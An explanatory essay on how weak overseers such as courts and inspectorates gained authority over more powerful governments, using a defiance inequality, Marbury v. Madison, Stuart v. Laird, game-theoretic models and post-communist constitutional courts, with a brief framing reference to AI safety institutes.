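# How weak oversight institutions gained authority over more powerful actors

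## What a weak overseer is, and why a stronger actor might obey it

Courts, inspectorates and standards bodies often oversee governments and companies far more powerful than themselves. An overseer judges, inspects or sets standards for others, and a weak one cannot itself force them to comply. The stronger actor could ignore it, cut its funding or close it. Some have done so, but others came to obey, sometimes to their considerable disadvantage. Political scientists and lawyers have long tried to explain why. The same question now arises for AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, because they examine the leading companies' models largely with the companies' consent.

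Alexander Hamilton gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Federalist 78*, published in May 1788 to defend the judiciary that the proposed US Constitution would create. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to put its judgments into effect. He meant this to reassure readers that the courts could hardly threaten anyone's liberty. Yet he also gave judges the duty to declare void any statute that contradicts the Constitution, which requires the weakest branch of government to police the others. To protect judges, he relied most on letting them keep their posts for as long as they behaved properly. This tenure stops a legislature from dismissing a judge who annoys it, but it doesn't make a president carry out the judge's order.

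As American courts paused dozens of the Trump administration's early actions, the host of a Niskanen Center podcast asked whether the judiciary has any real enforcement mechanism. The episode, *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, was an interview with three scholars of judicial review.

### Compliance and authority

Compliance means doing what the overseer asked in a particular case, while authority is a settled expectation that people will obey the overseer because the order came from it, even if they dislike the result. Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016), in *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts*, similarly describe legal authority as a response that does not depend on the content of the order. Under their test, which an outside observer can apply, the audience must both recognise an obligation to comply and take meaningful action towards giving the ruling effect.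 A public statement that the ruling is binding is not enough by itself, nor is conduct that merely happens to match the ruling. For example, if a government had already decided to scrap a tariff, doing so after a trade court's judgment gives the court no authority.

The test excludes motives by design, since nobody can observe them directly, but this makes some cases hard to interpret. In *Avena* (2004), the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to reconsider the convictions and sentences of fifty-one Mexican nationals on death row, because American officials had violated their right to help from their consulate. President George W. Bush disagreed with the ruling but directed state courts to give effect to it. The US Supreme Court later held his directive unconstitutional, although a few state courts and officials relied on *Avena* anyway and commuted at least one death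 sentence. Alter and colleagues count Bush's directive as recognition of the international court's authority. But the United States also withdrew its consent to the court's hearing future disputes under the same treaty, so the directive looks more like an attempt to comply once by a government that did not intend to keep obeying the court.

### A rule for when defiance pays

One inequality captures much of the reasoning about why a stronger actor would comply. The actor complies when

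b < p × a + r

Here b is what the actor gains by defying the overseer, and p is the chance that others notice the defiance. The penalty they then impose, such as lost votes, lost investors or a rebellion among the actor's own officials, is a. The last term, r, is the part of the overseer's value to the actor that defiance would destroy. Multiplying p by a gives the expected penalty, so a one-in-two chance of a penalty of 20 counts as 10.

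The rule simplifies a larger formal literature, much of which is covered in a survey, *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* (Staton and Moore 2011). In that literature, the overseer usually moves too, and chooses what to demand with the likely reaction in mind. The penalty also varies. Voters can punish a government for ignoring a court only if enough of them object and manage to act together, so a depends partly on what each voter expects the others to do.

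Suppose a government has collected a tax unlawfully and a court orders it to repay everyone. Repayment would cost the government 10, in whatever unit it uses to weigh money against political trouble. Few people follow the court's work, so p is only 0.3. If people noticed the government defying the order, the scandal would harm it by 20. The court also settles commercial disputes that the government wants settled, and open defiance would do 2 worth of damage to that service. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 8, which is less than 10, so the government keeps the money.

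| Situation | b | p | a | r | p × a + r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay everyone, few people watching | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 8 | Defiance |
| Stop collecting the tax from now on | 5 | 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 8 | Compliance |
| Repay everyone, newspapers cover the court | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Compliance |
| Repay everyone, all watch but few object | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Defiance |

The court can get its way by asking for less. An order to stop collecting the tax in future costs the government 5, which is less than the 8 it expects to lose by defying the court. The court can also wait until defiance is easier to see. Once newspapers report its judgments and p reaches 0.5, the government repays in full, though any p above 0.4 would be enough. In the last row, everybody sees the defiance, but the government still defies the court because the public does not much mind and publicity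 can only amplify anger that already exists.

The main ways weak overseers have gained authority each change one or more of these four terms. Restraint lowers b. The usual example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the US Supreme Court claimed a large power but required the government of the day to give up very little. Publicity raises p, which is the core of the political scientist Georg Vanberg's account of Germany's constitutional court. Allies inside the stronger party raise a, since a government that ignores a foreign tribunal may find it much harder to ignore its own judges. Technical knowledge can raise p, when an inspector spots a violation that a layman would miss, and it can raise r, when the company being inspected wants the inspector's advice. Voluntary standards gain a penalty once insurers and lawmakers adopt them, because a firm that refuses them may lose its insurance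 or break the law.

Stronger actors can lower the same terms by barring inspectors from the site (p), persuading the public that the overseer is biased (a), or finding a more pliable body to do the same job (r). Capture, in which the overseer comes to serve those it oversees, reduces b to almost nothing. The actor then complies with everything because the overseer no longer asks for anything that hurts it.

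### Usefulness and outside pressure

The two parts of the rule's right-hand side match a division in the research. Vanberg's 2015 survey of work on judicial authority contrasts "endogenous" explanations, which stress the benefits that independent courts provide to other policymakers, with "exogenous" ones, which stress the constraints that keep executives and legislators from undermining the courts. Endogenous explanations are about r, and exogenous ones are about p × a.

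Staton and Moore collect several reasons a ruler might value a court that sometimes rules against him. Lenders and investors put more trust in a government's promises if a court can hold the government to them. Tamir Moustafa has argued that even authoritarian states let courts exercise real control over some human rights questions to reassure investors. A court can also serve as insurance for politicians who expect to lose office, by protecting them and their policies from their successors. Hamilton made an earlier version of this argument when he warned that a man who profits from injustice today may be its victim tomorrow. Courts can also supply information by striking down policies that turn out badly but a divided legislature could never agree to repeal.

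Outside pressure may lead a government to comply with a court it regards as a nuisance, because voters would punish defiance or because the government's opponents control enough of the political system to block any attack on the judges.

An overseer that is obeyed because it is useful can expect obedience even when nobody is watching, but only while its service is worth more to the government than disobeying. A government that could gain a great deal from disobeying once, or that has only weeks left in office, may decide that it can do without the service. An overseer that is obeyed because of outside pressure can win cases in which the government has much more to lose, but it should expect trouble wherever the public cannot see what happened. Most real overseers rely on some of each. Karen Alter's idea of the court as a "trustee", which Staton and Moore also discuss, links usefulness to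 outside pressure. States create an international court to make their promises believable, so a state that openly refuses a judgment damages the credibility it set up the court to provide.

### Public loyalty to the overseer

For courts, much of the penalty comes from the public, and political scientists distinguish two kinds of public support. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, take the distinction from the political theorist David Easton. Specific support is approval of an institution's performance, including its recent decisions. Diffuse support is a more durable loyalty to the institution itself, which does not depend on liking its latest decision. SCOTUSblog, which covers the US Supreme Court, gives the standard wording for diffuse support, "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people tolerate outcomes they oppose.

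A weak overseer needs diffuse support most when its ruling is unpopular. If voters defend a court only when they agree with it, a government can safely ignore any ruling that most voters dislike. With enough diffuse support, some voters who wanted the court to decide differently will still punish the government for disobeying.

Scholars disagree about how separate the two attitudes are. James Gibson and his collaborators long treated them as largely independent. They argued that people absorb loyalty to courts early in life, along with other democratic values, and that these values restore the loyalty after a disappointing ruling. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston found instead that people judge the Supreme Court by how far its rulings are from their own ideology. Davis and Hitt take a middle position, arguing that disappointments add up over time until they exhaust people's loyalty.

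Evidence from the *Dobbs* decision of June 2022, which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, suggests a closer link between the Supreme Court's rulings and public support for it. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson 2024) compared national surveys that asked the same three questions about diffuse support, or loyalty to the Court itself. The share of respondents who gave no supportive answers was 31.5% in July 2020 and 25.5% in March 2021. It jumped to 45.0% just after *Dobbs* and was still 40.7% in February 2023. The small recovery between the last two surveys could be chance. Each survey drew a new sample, so the figures cannot show which individuals changed their minds, but the drop in support lasted more than half a year, a long time for an attitude that researchers had thought barely changed. Gibson also found that belief in the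 rule of law was the strongest predictor of loyalty to the Court in 2023, so support may still recover slowly, as his earlier work would predict.

The loss also differs by party. Davis and Hitt find that Republicans now show consistently higher diffuse support for the Court than Democrats do, whereas voters in both parties once supported it. If that gap lasts, the penalty for defying the Court will depend on who defies it. A Democratic president who ignored the Court would answer to a base that already thinks poorly of it. Davis and Hitt still think the remaining support is probably enough to stave off reform of the Court.

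### Why compliance rates mislead

How often others do as an overseer asks is a poor measure of its authority, because the overseer chooses what to ask.

The government in the example above obeys any order that costs it less than 8. If a timid court issues ten orders costing 3 each, the government obeys them all and gives up 30 in total. If a bolder court issues six orders costing 7 each and four costing 10 each, the government obeys only the first six, but gives up 42. The bolder court has made the government give up more, even though its compliance rate is 60% and the timid court's is 100%. The compliance rate also may not reflect growth in a court's authority. If press coverage raises the government's limit from 8 to 12, the timid court's rate stays at 100%.

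Staton and Moore build this point into their two-part definition of judicial power. A court is autonomous to the extent that its decisions reflect its own view of the law, and effective to the extent that it can make the state comply with decisions the state dislikes. A court with no autonomy can look effective while being, in their word, a "lackey", so they call it fallacious to infer power from compliance alone. They also hold that compliance matters, since an autonomous court that everybody ignores has little power.

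A court that rules against the government is not necessarily autonomous. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled against the military junta in the early 1980s, even in cases about unlawful detention. Staton and Moore report Gretchen Helmke's explanation that judges who see a regime failing may rule against it to keep their posts under the next one.

Compliance rates also leave out everything that never reaches a ruling. Hamilton expected legislators who foresaw trouble from the courts to moderate their bills in advance, and he thought this influence on the character of government greater than most people realised. Alter and colleagues describe a similar effect across borders. Ireland changed its rules on voting by prisoners in response to a European Court of Human Rights judgment against the United Kingdom, which itself refused to comply. A count of compliance by the losing party would record only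 the British refusal. Compliance rates can also hide a court's weakness. Businesses in East Africa told the legal scholar James Gathii that violations of the region's trade rules were widespread, but they did not take them to the East African Court of Justice, so these violations would not lower the court's compliance rate.

Better evidence comes from rulings that the stronger actor plainly did not want and could have ignored, and from changes in how others in the same position behave. Such evidence is scarce. In 2011, Staton and Moore found no systematic worldwide data on whether governments obey courts, and the cross-country measures of judicial autonomy available then relied on expert summaries rather than judges' actions.

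### Degrees of weakness

Few overseers are wholly powerless, and how weak one is depends on whom it faces. Scholars who contrast domestic courts with international ones often point out that the state enforces a domestic court's rulings. Staton and Moore accept this for disputes between private citizens. But when the state itself loses a case, it must carry out a judgment against itself, which leaves a supreme court in much the same position as an international tribunal. Inspectorates vary in the same way. Some could prosecute the firms they visited, a much greater power than only issuing judgments, but they still needed a court willing to convict and a government willing to keep paying the inspectors.

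Authority also comes in degrees. Alter and colleagues call a court's authority narrow when only the parties to a case act on its ruling, intermediate when officials and potential litigants in similar cases do too, and extensive when lawyers, industries, scholars and campaign groups also do. A court can have more authority in one area of law than in another. The Andean Tribunal of Justice, which serves a group of South American states, has extensive authority over patents and trademarks. It has at best narrow authority in the rest of its work, where it has issued far fewer rulings and built few ties with the people who might use it.

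## The early US Supreme Court: Marbury v. Madison and Stuart v. Laird

In February 1803, the US Supreme Court ruled in Marbury v. Madison that President Thomas Jefferson's administration had broken the law, but it did not order the administration to remedy the violation. It also struck down part of an Act of Congress. Six days later, in Stuart v. Laird, it let stand the statute that Jefferson cared about most. Textbooks often credit this restraint with winning the Court its later power, but historians have found many reasons to doubt that account.

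### The attack on the Federalist judges

In the election of 1800 the Federalists, the party of President John Adams, lost both the presidency and Congress to Jefferson's Republicans. They spent their last weeks in office securing their hold on the judiciary. Adams made his Secretary of State, John Marshall, Chief Justice, and Marshall did both jobs until Adams left. On 13 February 1801 Adams signed a Judiciary Act that created six circuit courts, and he filled their sixteen new judgeships with Federalists appointed for life. The Act had the respectable purpose of freeing Supreme Court justices from "riding circuit", the exhausting duty of travelling to sit in regional courts whose decisions their own Court then heard on appeal. But it also shrank the Supreme Court from the next vacancy, which would have denied the new president his first appointment, as the legal scholar Michael McConnell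 notes in *The Story of Marbury v. Madison*.

A smaller law, passed on 27 February, created justices of the peace for the new District of Columbia, with five-year terms. Adams signed their commissions on the last evening of his presidency. Marshall sealed them but did not get them all delivered. Jefferson found the undelivered ones at the State Department and told his officials to keep them. One was for William Marbury, a Georgetown businessman. In December 1801 Marbury asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring an official to perform a legal duty. He wanted the writ to make the new Secretary of State, James Madison, hand over his commission, and the Court agreed to hear him.

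Few people cared who became a justice of the peace, and the Republicans' main target was the sixteen circuit judges. Congress repealed the Judiciary Act by 16 votes to 15 in the Senate and 59 to 32 in the House, and the Repeal Act became law on 8 March 1802. It abolished the judges' courts and sent the Supreme Court justices back to riding circuit. Federalists called the repeal unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour. To delay a Supreme Court ruling on the question, Congress passed the Amendatory Act in April, which cancelled the Court's June term. The justices could not meet as a court until February 1803, fourteen months after their last session.

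The cancelled term also left each justice to decide alone whether to ride circuit. Marshall wrote to his colleagues that he had constitutional scruples about it, but that the consequences of refusing might be very serious. Samuel Chase, the fiercest Federalist among them, answered that a single judge who refused "must sink under it". All the justices rode circuit. Federalist lawyers challenged the repeal in the circuit courts, but usually withdrew their claims after talking privately with the justice, according to Oxford University Press's notes on *Stuart v. Laird*. Marshall rejected one claim without writing an opinion.

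In February 1803, just before the Court was due to meet, the Republicans opened impeachment proceedings against John Pickering, a Federalist judge in New Hampshire who drank heavily and was probably insane. Federalists expected Chase to be next, and then Marshall.

### Marbury's three questions

Madison had not even sent a lawyer, and if the Court ordered him to deliver the commission, Jefferson would almost certainly ignore the order. Congress might also treat it as a reason to impeach the justices. Turning Marbury away, however, would make the Court look afraid. Marshall's opinion in *Marbury v. Madison*, delivered on 24 February, addressed three questions in order.

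Marshall first held that Marbury had a right to the commission. An appointment was complete once the president had signed the commission and the Secretary of State had sealed it, even if it was never delivered. Because the law gave a justice of the peace five years in office and the president could not dismiss him at will, withholding the commission violated Marbury's legal right.

Marshall next asked whether the law gave Marbury a remedy. He held that courts could not examine acts that the Constitution left to the president's discretion, such as choosing whom to nominate. But if a law gave an official a specific duty and somebody's rights depended on it, that person could go to court. Marshall's example was a wounded veteran whom Congress had directed the Secretary at War to put on the pension list. He reasoned that the veteran would have a remedy if the Secretary refused, and concluded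 that Marbury had one too.

The last question was whether the Supreme Court could provide the remedy. Marshall wrote that mandamus was the right remedy and that section 13 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 authorised the Court to issue it to federal officials. But the Constitution gives the Court original jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear a case first, only where a state or a foreign diplomat is involved. Other cases must reach it on appeal. Marbury had brought his case directly to the Court, and Congress could not add to the kinds of cases the Court could hear first. The Court therefore held this part of section 13 void and did not issue the order Marbury wanted.

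Marshall took up the questions in an unusual order. Courts normally settle jurisdiction first and stop if they have none, as the political scientist Mark Graber points out in *The Passive-Aggressive Virtues* (1995). If Marshall had done so, he would never have considered whether Jefferson's conduct was lawful. About two decades later, Jefferson was still complaining that this part of the opinion was "merely an obiter dissertation", a discussion the case did not require.

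The reasoning had other weak points. McConnell notes that the Constitution appears to let Congress make exceptions to the split between original and appellate cases, and that the Court had used the mandamus power several times in the 1790s. But the ruling gave Jefferson no order to disobey. He kept the commission, so his gain from defying the Court, the b in the rule for when defiance is worthwhile, was zero.

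### Stuart v. Laird

The challenge to the Repeal Act reached the full Court through an ordinary lawsuit. John Laird had won a judgment against Hugh Stuart in one of the circuit courts created in 1801. To satisfy the judgment, a marshal seized a group of enslaved people and took a bond for their delivery on the day of the sale, but nobody delivered them. By the time Laird tried to enforce the bond, the Repeal Act had abolished that court, so he went to the restored circuit court, where Marshall was sitting. Stuart argued that this court had no authority over the case.

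Stuart's lawyer, Charles Lee, had also represented Marbury. Lee argued that Congress had removed sixteen judges "at a stroke", though none had misbehaved. He added that the justices had no commissions as circuit judges. Even with commissions, he said, they could not sit as trial judges, because the Constitution let the Supreme Court hear only a few categories of cases first. The Court had just relied on a very similar argument in refusing to help Marbury.

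Justice William Paterson rejected Lee's case on 2 March 1803 in a short opinion in *Stuart v. Laird*. He held that Congress could set up lower courts as it saw fit and move cases between them. The justices had ridden circuit since the judicial system began, and he called those years of practice "an irresistible answer" to the recent objection. Paterson did not decide whether Congress could dismiss the sixteen judges. Marshall took no part because he had tried the case in the lower court.

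McConnell finds the reasoning in *Stuart* hard to reconcile with *Marbury*. The Court upheld circuit riding because the First Congress had established it and the justices had gone along, but the week before it had struck down a mandamus power that the First Congress had granted and the justices had used. He suggests that the justices may have been hinting that they had yielded to pressure in *Stuart*. The Republican press at the time was delighted with both results.

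### Conceding an outcome and conceding a power

In both cases the Court let the stronger side win but kept its claim to decide. Marbury never became a justice of the peace and the circuit judges never got their courts back, but the justices could still review the next statute. When an overseer concedes a power instead of an outcome, it gives up a tool of oversight that may be much harder to recover. The Court made a small concession of this kind in *Marbury*, when it gave up the right to hear mandamus petitions directly. It made a larger one in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), when it renounced the federal courts' power to punish crimes that no statute had defined. Republicans had particularly feared that power because it let judges act without any law from Congress.

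Marshall privately considered giving up far more. The House impeached Pickering on the day of the *Stuart* ruling, and the Senate convicted him on 12 March 1804. That same day the House impeached Chase, who had denounced the Republicans while addressing a grand jury. While Chase was in danger, Marshall wrote to him and suggested giving Congress "appellate jurisdiction" over the judges' legal opinions, so that it could reverse a ruling it disliked and leave the judge in office. The Court might then have kept its members but lost the final say on every statute. The Senate acquitted Chase on 1 March 1805, and nothing came of the idea.

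The acquittal is the best evidence that restraint protected the Court. The historian Robert McCloskey thought that many senators, including some Republicans, were not angry enough to destroy the judges' independence, because Marshall's Court had done little to provoke them. But the Republicans also handled the prosecution badly, and nobody can tell how the senators would have voted if the Court had struck down the Repeal Act.

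### A game between Marshall and Jefferson

Jack Knight and Lee Epstein's *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* (1996) models the conflict as a game between Jefferson and Marshall, each representing his institution. Neither man could be sure how an impeachment would end, so the game represents Congress only by q, the probability that an attempt to remove Marshall succeeds.

The game starts after the Court has agreed to hear Marbury's case. Jefferson can try to impeach Marshall at once, get Congress to pass the Repeal Act, or do neither and wait for the ruling on Marbury. If Jefferson chooses repeal, Marshall, sitting on circuit, must uphold the Act or strike it down. If Marshall strikes it down, Jefferson can impeach him or appeal to the full Court. Marshall then decides Marbury's case and, after that, rules on the Repeal Act for the full Court. Jefferson moves last and can accept the results,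 impeach Marshall or, if the Court has ordered delivery of the commission, refuse to deliver it.

Knight and Epstein score each ending on four issues:

- V is 1 if judicial review is established, and −1 if it is defeated.
- C is 1 if the Repeal Act fails, and −1 if it stands.
- O is 1 if the Federalists get the disputed offices, and −1 if the Republicans do.
- I is 1 if an impeachment fails, and −1 if it succeeds.

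An issue that stays as it was scores 0. From their reading of the historical record, Knight and Epstein judged that Marshall cared most about judicial review and Jefferson most about the structure of the courts. The payoffs are

Marshall: 3V + 2C + O + I

Jefferson: −3C − 2O − I, then + V if he favours judicial review or − V if he opposes it

Historians disagree about Jefferson's view of judicial review, so Knight and Epstein solved the game under both interpretations. They worked backwards from the last move, first finding Jefferson's best reply to each possible set of rulings, then the rulings Marshall would choose if he foresaw those replies. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one available at every point in the game.

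If Jefferson favours judicial review and accepts the rulings that Marshall's Court actually made, he scores 3 for the repeal, 2 for the offices and 1 for judicial review, a total of 6. If he instead impeaches Marshall and wins, he gains 1 for the removal but loses 2, because judicial review is assumed in the game to fall with Marshall, so he ends with 5. He also ends with 5 if the impeachment fails. He therefore leaves Marshall alone whatever the value of q.

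The table applies the same payoffs to all of Marshall's choices after the repeal has passed, with q at 0.8.

| Marshall's rulings | Reply and Marshall's payoff if Jefferson favours judicial review | Reply and Marshall's payoff if Jefferson opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny commission, strike down section 13, uphold repeal (the historical rulings) | Accepts, 0 | Impeaches, −5.4 |
| Deny commission, uphold section 13, uphold repeal | Impeaches, −3.6 | Impeaches, −3.6 |
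| Deny commission, strike down section 13, strike down repeal | Impeaches, −4.6 | Impeaches, −4.6 |
| Deny commission, uphold section 13, strike down repeal | Impeaches, −4.6 | Impeaches, −4.6 |
| Order delivery, strike down section 13, uphold repeal | Refuses to deliver, 0 | Impeaches, −5.0 |
| Order delivery, strike down section 13, strike down repeal | Impeaches, −4.2 | Impeaches, −4.2 |

If Jefferson favours judicial review, the historical rulings are an equilibrium whenever q is above one half. When q is below one half, Jefferson never asks for the repeal, because Marshall would strike it down and probably survive. Knight and Epstein conclude that *Stuart* saved Marshall's job, since Jefferson could tolerate *Marbury* but would have moved against Marshall if he had struck down the Repeal Act.

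In the game, Jefferson may impeach Marshall even if Marshall gives way on everything, including section 13. This happens when Jefferson opposes judicial review and q, the chance that an impeachment succeeds, is 0.8. Accepting the rulings would give Jefferson 5, while an impeachment gives him 6 if it succeeds and 4 if it fails, or 5.6 on average. Since this version does not match what happened, Knight and Epstein infer that Jefferson did favour judicial review and that Marshall knew it. They attribute the Court's new power more to the politics of the moment than to any brilliant move by Marshall. They also suspect that Boris Yeltsin suspended Russia's Constitutional Court in 1993 because he believed in his own strength.

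The inference about Jefferson depends on the game's payoffs, some of which are odd. In the fifth row of the table, Marshall orders delivery and Jefferson ignores him, yet both men score the same as they do under the historical rulings. Open defiance of the Court therefore makes neither man worse off in the game, although many historians think Marshall most wanted to avoid it. The game explains *Stuart* better than it explains why Marbury got no order. It also omits the simplest way for Marbury to win, in which the Court upholds section 13 and issues the writ. Finally, q stays the same whatever Marshall does, but a provocative ruling would have raised it if McCloskey was right about the senators.

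Knight and Epstein write that their game gives a partial explanation, because it covers only how judicial review was introduced. A full account would also have to explain why later politicians, who faced different Courts and different incentives, continued to respect it.

### Whether restraint bought later authority

One objection to the popular account, in which Marshall lost a minor case to gain the power of judicial review, is that the Court already had that power. State courts had struck down state laws before 1803, lower federal courts had reviewed both state and federal laws, and the Supreme Court had considered the constitutionality of several Acts of Congress. In 1792 five of the six justices, sitting on circuit, refused to carry out a statute that required judges to process pension claims and allowed the executive and Congress to review their decisions. Michael Klarman (2001), in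 *How Great Were the "Great" Marshall Court Decisions?*, concluded that *Marbury* could not have established a power that people already widely accepted.

Larry Kramer (2003), in *Marbury and the retreat from judicial supremacy*, argued that some Federalists were already claiming by the mid-1790s that the judges' reading of the Constitution should bind everyone. In his account, voters rejected that claim in the elections of 1800 and 1802, and Marshall backed away from it. If Kramer is right, the Court claimed less authority in 1803 than its supporters had claimed for it a few years earlier.

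Jefferson also had little to fear from judicial review. In 1789 he had recommended a bill of rights to Madison partly because it would give judges a legal check on government. In the 1790s his party complained that the courts would not strike down Federalist laws. Once in power, it mainly wanted a smaller government, which gave judges few new laws to strike down. Law & Liberty's essay *What Did John Marshall Accomplish in Marbury v. Madison?* notes that Marshall's Court never struck down a Jeffersonian policy, and concludes that Jefferson won both the immediate dispute and the larger conflict.

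The Jeffersonians disliked Marshall's claim that courts could give orders to the executive, and they did not yield on that point. In 1808 Jefferson's Attorney General, Caesar Rodney, issued a formal opinion that federal courts had no authority to send writs of mandamus to executive officers. According to McConnell, the Court did not assert such a power again until the 1840s. This is strong evidence against the popular story, because it concerns the part of *Marbury* that the government most wanted to resist.

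Later judges seldom used *Marbury* in the way textbooks suggest. The political scientist Robert Lowry Clinton found that the Supreme Court did not cite it in support of judicial review until 1887. Earlier citations mostly concerned jurisdiction and mandamus. The Court cited it for judicial review again in 1895, eight more times before 1958, and then in fifty cases over the next 25 years. In *Making a Mountain Out of a Molehill?* (2012), Keith Whittington and Amanda Rinderle widened the search to lower federal courts, state supreme courts, Congress, the executive and legal treatises, and found that Clinton had overstated the case's obscurity. But they agreed that nineteenth-century legal writers did not generally think *Marbury* had given the Court the final say on the Constitution.

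The Court's later growth in power may owe more to politicians than to Marshall. Scott Lemieux's *Judicial Supremacy, Judicial Power, and the Finality of Constitutional Rulings* (2017) reviews research showing that elected officials often strengthened the courts because it suited them. Whittington, for example, found that presidents repeatedly used judicial power to pursue their own policies. Legislators can also benefit when a court decides a politically dangerous issue for them. While abortion was a constitutional right, a Republican whose district supported that right could publicly oppose it without risk of changing the law. Lemieux doubts that "supremacy" is the right word for a power that depends so heavily on other people's choices.

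The main reply is that the Court itself helped make attacks on it politically risky. *Judicial Review, the Long-Run Game* (Houck 2014) argues that the justices persuaded the public to see some disputes as matters of law, which courts could properly settle. When a ruling on a new subject went unchallenged, later justices could cite it as a precedent, and the public gradually came to regard that subject as legal too. A politician who then attacked the Court over that subject risked a larger backlash. Houck traces this process through Marshall's Court, the first cases on the post-Civil War amendments, and the twentieth-century disputes over electoral districts.

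Restraint matters in Houck's account because a ruling that provokes a successful attack cannot become a useful precedent. His argument is plausible, but there are no opinion surveys from Marshall's time, and three periods in which the Court gained authority cannot show how often the same method fails. There is better evidence that restraint helped the Court survive. It was in danger between 1802 and 1805, and it avoided giving its enemies a reason to unite against it. Its survival allowed later politicians to strengthen it but did not oblige them to do so.

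### Cohens v. Virginia and Worcester v. Georgia

Eighteen years after *Marbury*, Marshall was still using much the same method. Congress had authorised the city of Washington to hold lotteries to pay for public works, but Virginia banned the sale of out-of-state tickets. When Virginia fined the Cohen brothers $100 for selling Washington tickets in the state, they appealed to the Supreme Court. Virginia argued that the Court could not hear the case. In *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821), the justices unanimously rejected that argument and held that people convicted under state law could appeal to the federal courts on constitutional grounds. They then upheld the fine, reasoning that Congress had not meant to authorise ticket sales outside the capital.

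Graber considers this reading of the lottery law highly implausible. Two years earlier, in *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the Court had stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank, and leading lawyers, including the US Attorney General, thought the same principle protected the lottery. By misreading the statute, Marshall avoided explaining why the lottery differed from the bank and left Virginia with no order to resist. Graber concludes that judicial review was still not well established in 1821, since a court secure in its power would not need to twist the law to avoid using that power. Virginia's politicians attacked the ruling despite this concession, and opponents in Congress tried to repeal the provision that let the Court review state decisions.

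*Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) shows what could happen when the Court gave an order that the stronger side did not want to obey. Georgia was trying to take over Cherokee land. In 1831 the Cherokee Nation asked the Court to intervene, and Marshall declined jurisdiction but made clear that he sympathised with the Cherokees. Declining to rule was harder in the next case, because Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, sentencing him to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee territory without a state licence. The Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there and reversed his conviction.

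Georgia had not sent a lawyer to the hearing, and it now ignored the judgment. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokees to move west, did nothing to help Worcester. Worcester stayed in prison until January 1833, when he gave up his legal fight and the governor released him. In 1838 federal troops began forcing most of the Cherokees from their land. Georgia had far more to gain from defiance than Jefferson had in *Marbury*, and after almost thirty years of careful rulings the Court still lacked the authority to make the state release Worcester.

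### Cooper v. Aaron and the claim of supremacy

After *Marbury*, the Court did not strike down another Act of Congress until *Dred Scott* in 1857. It first claimed that its reading of the Constitution bound every other official a century later, in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). Arkansas's governor and legislature had resisted the desegregation of a Little Rock high school, which federal courts had ordered after *Brown v. Board of Education*. The justices unanimously quoted Marshall's line that it is the duty of judges "to say what the law is". They added that the federal judiciary was supreme in interpreting the Constitution, and presented this as settled doctrine.

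In *Judicial Supremacy and Our Two Constitutions*, Clinton (2020) argues that the Court first claimed the final say on the Constitution's meaning in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), and that *Marbury* did not support this claim. Clinton is a committed opponent of judicial supremacy, but Whittington and Rinderle also describe the Court's reading of *Marbury* as contentious. They credit *Cooper* with making *Marbury* the modern symbol of judicial power.

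By then the Court also had the president's help, which it had lacked in 1832. Dwight Eisenhower had sent soldiers to Little Rock in September 1957 to escort nine Black students into the school.

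## Restraint in other courts: when giving way now brings authority later

The Supreme Court was more than 160 years old when Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, and too much had changed since *Marbury* to tell how much its early restraint still mattered. The constitutional courts that Eastern European countries set up after communism offer a clearer test. They were similar in design, began with little public loyalty, and faced governments that had never had to obey independent judges. When members of Russia's new court once asked their American counterparts how they made sure others carried out their decisions, the Americans did not understand the question.

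### Tolerance intervals

Epstein, Shvetsova and Knight (2001), in *The Role of Constitutional Courts in the Establishment and Maintenance*, modelled a constitutional court's dealings with a president and two chambers of parliament. Each of these elected actors has a preferred policy on any subject. Attacking the court has drawbacks for them, so each will tolerate rulings that differ somewhat from that policy. The tolerance interval is the range of rulings an actor will accept without overriding the court, ignoring it or punishing its judges.

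A hypothetical scale for dividing power runs from 0, which gives everything to the president, to 100, which gives everything to parliament. The president's favourite point is 10 and parliament's is 90, and each loses 1 for every point between a ruling and its favourite. An actor could recover that loss by defying the court, so the loss is the b in the rule for when defiance is worthwhile. If either would lose 25 by defying the court, the president accepts any ruling up to 35 and parliament accepts any ruling from 65 upwards. No ruling is acceptable to both, and both may defy a court that rules at 50. If either would lose 50 by defying the court, the president accepts any ruling up to 60 and parliament accepts any from 40 upwards. Both then accept any ruling between 40 and 60, so a court whose own favourite point is 55 can rule there as if nobody constrained it.

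Four things determine the width of an interval. An actor tolerates less on subjects it cares about strongly. It tolerates more if the judges can agree on a clear ruling in that area of law, if the public likes the ruling, and if the public has confidence in the court, which is called diffuse support. The model's long-run prediction depends on diffuse support. When a court rules inside the overlap, the other branches comply, the public sees this and gains confidence in the court, and the intervals widen. Repeated rulings outside the overlap narrow them. Epstein and her co-authors assume that consistent compliance creates this confidence, but they do not assume that popular rulings do.

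A young court should therefore refuse cases on subjects where the intervals do not overlap, and build its authority by deciding cases on other subjects. It can wait because it will outlast individual presidents and parliaments.

### The Russian Constitutional Court

Russia created its Constitutional Court in 1991 and gave it unusually broad powers. The judges could serve until age 65, take up some cases on their own initiative and advise on impeaching the president. In one of their earliest rulings, they struck down President Boris Yeltsin's decree merging the police and the internal security forces, because only parliament could create ministries. Yeltsin was puzzled to learn that the ruling bound him, but he complied after "some coaxing" from the Court's chair, Valery Zorkin.

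The Court's next prominent order failed. Tatarstan, a republic within Russia, planned a referendum on whether it was a sovereign state, and in March 1992 the Court ruled the question unconstitutional. Parliament backed the Court and asked Yeltsin to enforce the ruling, but Tatarstan held the vote anyway.

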